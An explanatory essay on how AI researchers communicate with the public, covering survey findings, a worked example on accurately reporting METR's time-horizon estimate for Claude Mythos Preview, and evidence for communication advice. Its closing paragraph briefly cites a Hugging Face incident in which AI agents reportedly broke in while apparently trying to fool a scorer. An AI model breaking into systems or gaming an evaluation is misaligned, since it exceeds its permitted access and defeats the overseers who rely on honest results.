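*Visions, Values, Voices*, published in 2025 by a University College London team, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers as part of a project on giving the public a greater say in AI. They were considerably more optimistic about AI than the British public, and Pew had found a similar gap in the United States. The researchers did not all agree, and those who answered may be more interested in the public than those who ignored the survey.

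This difference matters for communication because an optimistic researcher may think that a worried person simply lacks information, a belief that Morgan and Fischhoff criticise. Many people who fear for their jobs already understand that AI can do useful work, and explaining the technology again won't tell them who will benefit.

Researchers also complain that the public hears too much hype. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, 79 percent of 475 respondents, mostly academics, said the general perception of AI's abilities did not match reality. Their complaint was about exaggeration, but a mismatch can also go the other way, as when the public expects slower progress than experts do. A researcher who assumes that every listener has been misled by hype may correct a mistake the listener hasn't made.

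### A worked example: METR's "at least 16 hours"

METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how easily a careful measurement can mislead. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of the model to its chart with a "50% time horizon" of at least 16 hours and a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR gives AI systems tasks on computers, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It also times skilled people doing such tasks, or estimates how long they would need. AI systems succeed less often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results:

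p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success declines with task length. When t equals h, p is exactly one half. If h were 16 hours and β were 1, for example, the system would succeed at 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour ones.

METR calculates the interval by repeating the estimate on many random samples of its tasks. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that take people that long. When a system succeeds at most of the available tasks, the data give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

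A journalist might mistakenly write, "Anthropic's new AI can work on its own for 16 hours." The 16 hours are how long the task would take a skilled person, and the AI may finish much sooner. The sentence also leaves out the failures and suggests that the result applies to any kind of work. An office manager who reads it may reasonably conclude that the system could replace two days of her work, although METR did not test her job.

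A more accurate version would be: "METR estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two working days, but the true length could be anything from one day to seven. The tests were mostly programming."

"Mostly of programming" keeps readers from applying the result to nursing or law. "Early version" matters because the model that customers use may perform differently. "About half the time" shows that the system often fails, which "can do" would hide. "Would succeed" shows that the figure comes from a fitted curve, and "a skilled person" shows whose time METR measured. Eight-hour working days are easier to imagine than a 16-hour task, which could sound like an all-night shift.

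The range replaces "at least". METR used those words because its tests could not reliably measure a longer horizon, but most readers would take them to mean that 16 hours is a guaranteed minimum. It isn't, because the interval runs from 8.5 hours (about one working day) to 55 hours (almost seven working days). The sentence names METR so readers can check the result and know that it did not come from Anthropic.

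The sentence still leaves out that METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, while people at work often have to find out what a client wants. A longer article could explain this and add that METR has too few long tasks to be more precise. An editor could also test the sentence by asking a few readers how long the AI worked, and revise it again if several answered "two days".

### Which advice has evidence behind it

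Some recommendations have support from experiments or repeated research, although much of it is about other subjects.

- Put a number beside any word for probability. This increased correct readings of the climate panel's phrases from 27 to 40 percent, so writers should also test whether readers understood the number.
- Give a numerical range when a measurement is uncertain. It costs little trust and works better than saying vaguely that the figure is uncertain.
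- Ask people what they already believe before writing, and test the draft on them. In dozens of applications of the mental models method, interviews have revealed misunderstandings on both sides.
- Tell readers what they can do. Fear appeals work better with such advice, at least in studies that were mostly about health.
- Do not expect a later correction to undo a frightening message. The evidence for this comes from one set of experiments, so it is weaker than the rest.

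The remaining recommendations are matters of judgement. A researcher who thinks extinction is likely must decide whether to say so first or start with jobs because more people will listen, and experiments can only help estimate how each choice affects an audience. Whether to publish a personal probability is also a matter of judgement, though a writer who does so can at least say whose it is and how others' estimates differ.

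Researchers also disagree about how much agreement to wait for before warning the public. Waiting for a consensus may delay the warning too long, but a researcher who speaks alone may give a minority view more weight than it deserves. A reasonable practice is to separate what has happened, what researchers infer from it and what they fear could happen next. For the Hugging Face attack, that would mean first reporting that the agents broke in, then that investigators think they were trying to fool a scorer, and only then that a more capable system might do something worse. Nobody has shown that this helps readers understand AI danger better, but it lets them reject the prediction without doubting the event.
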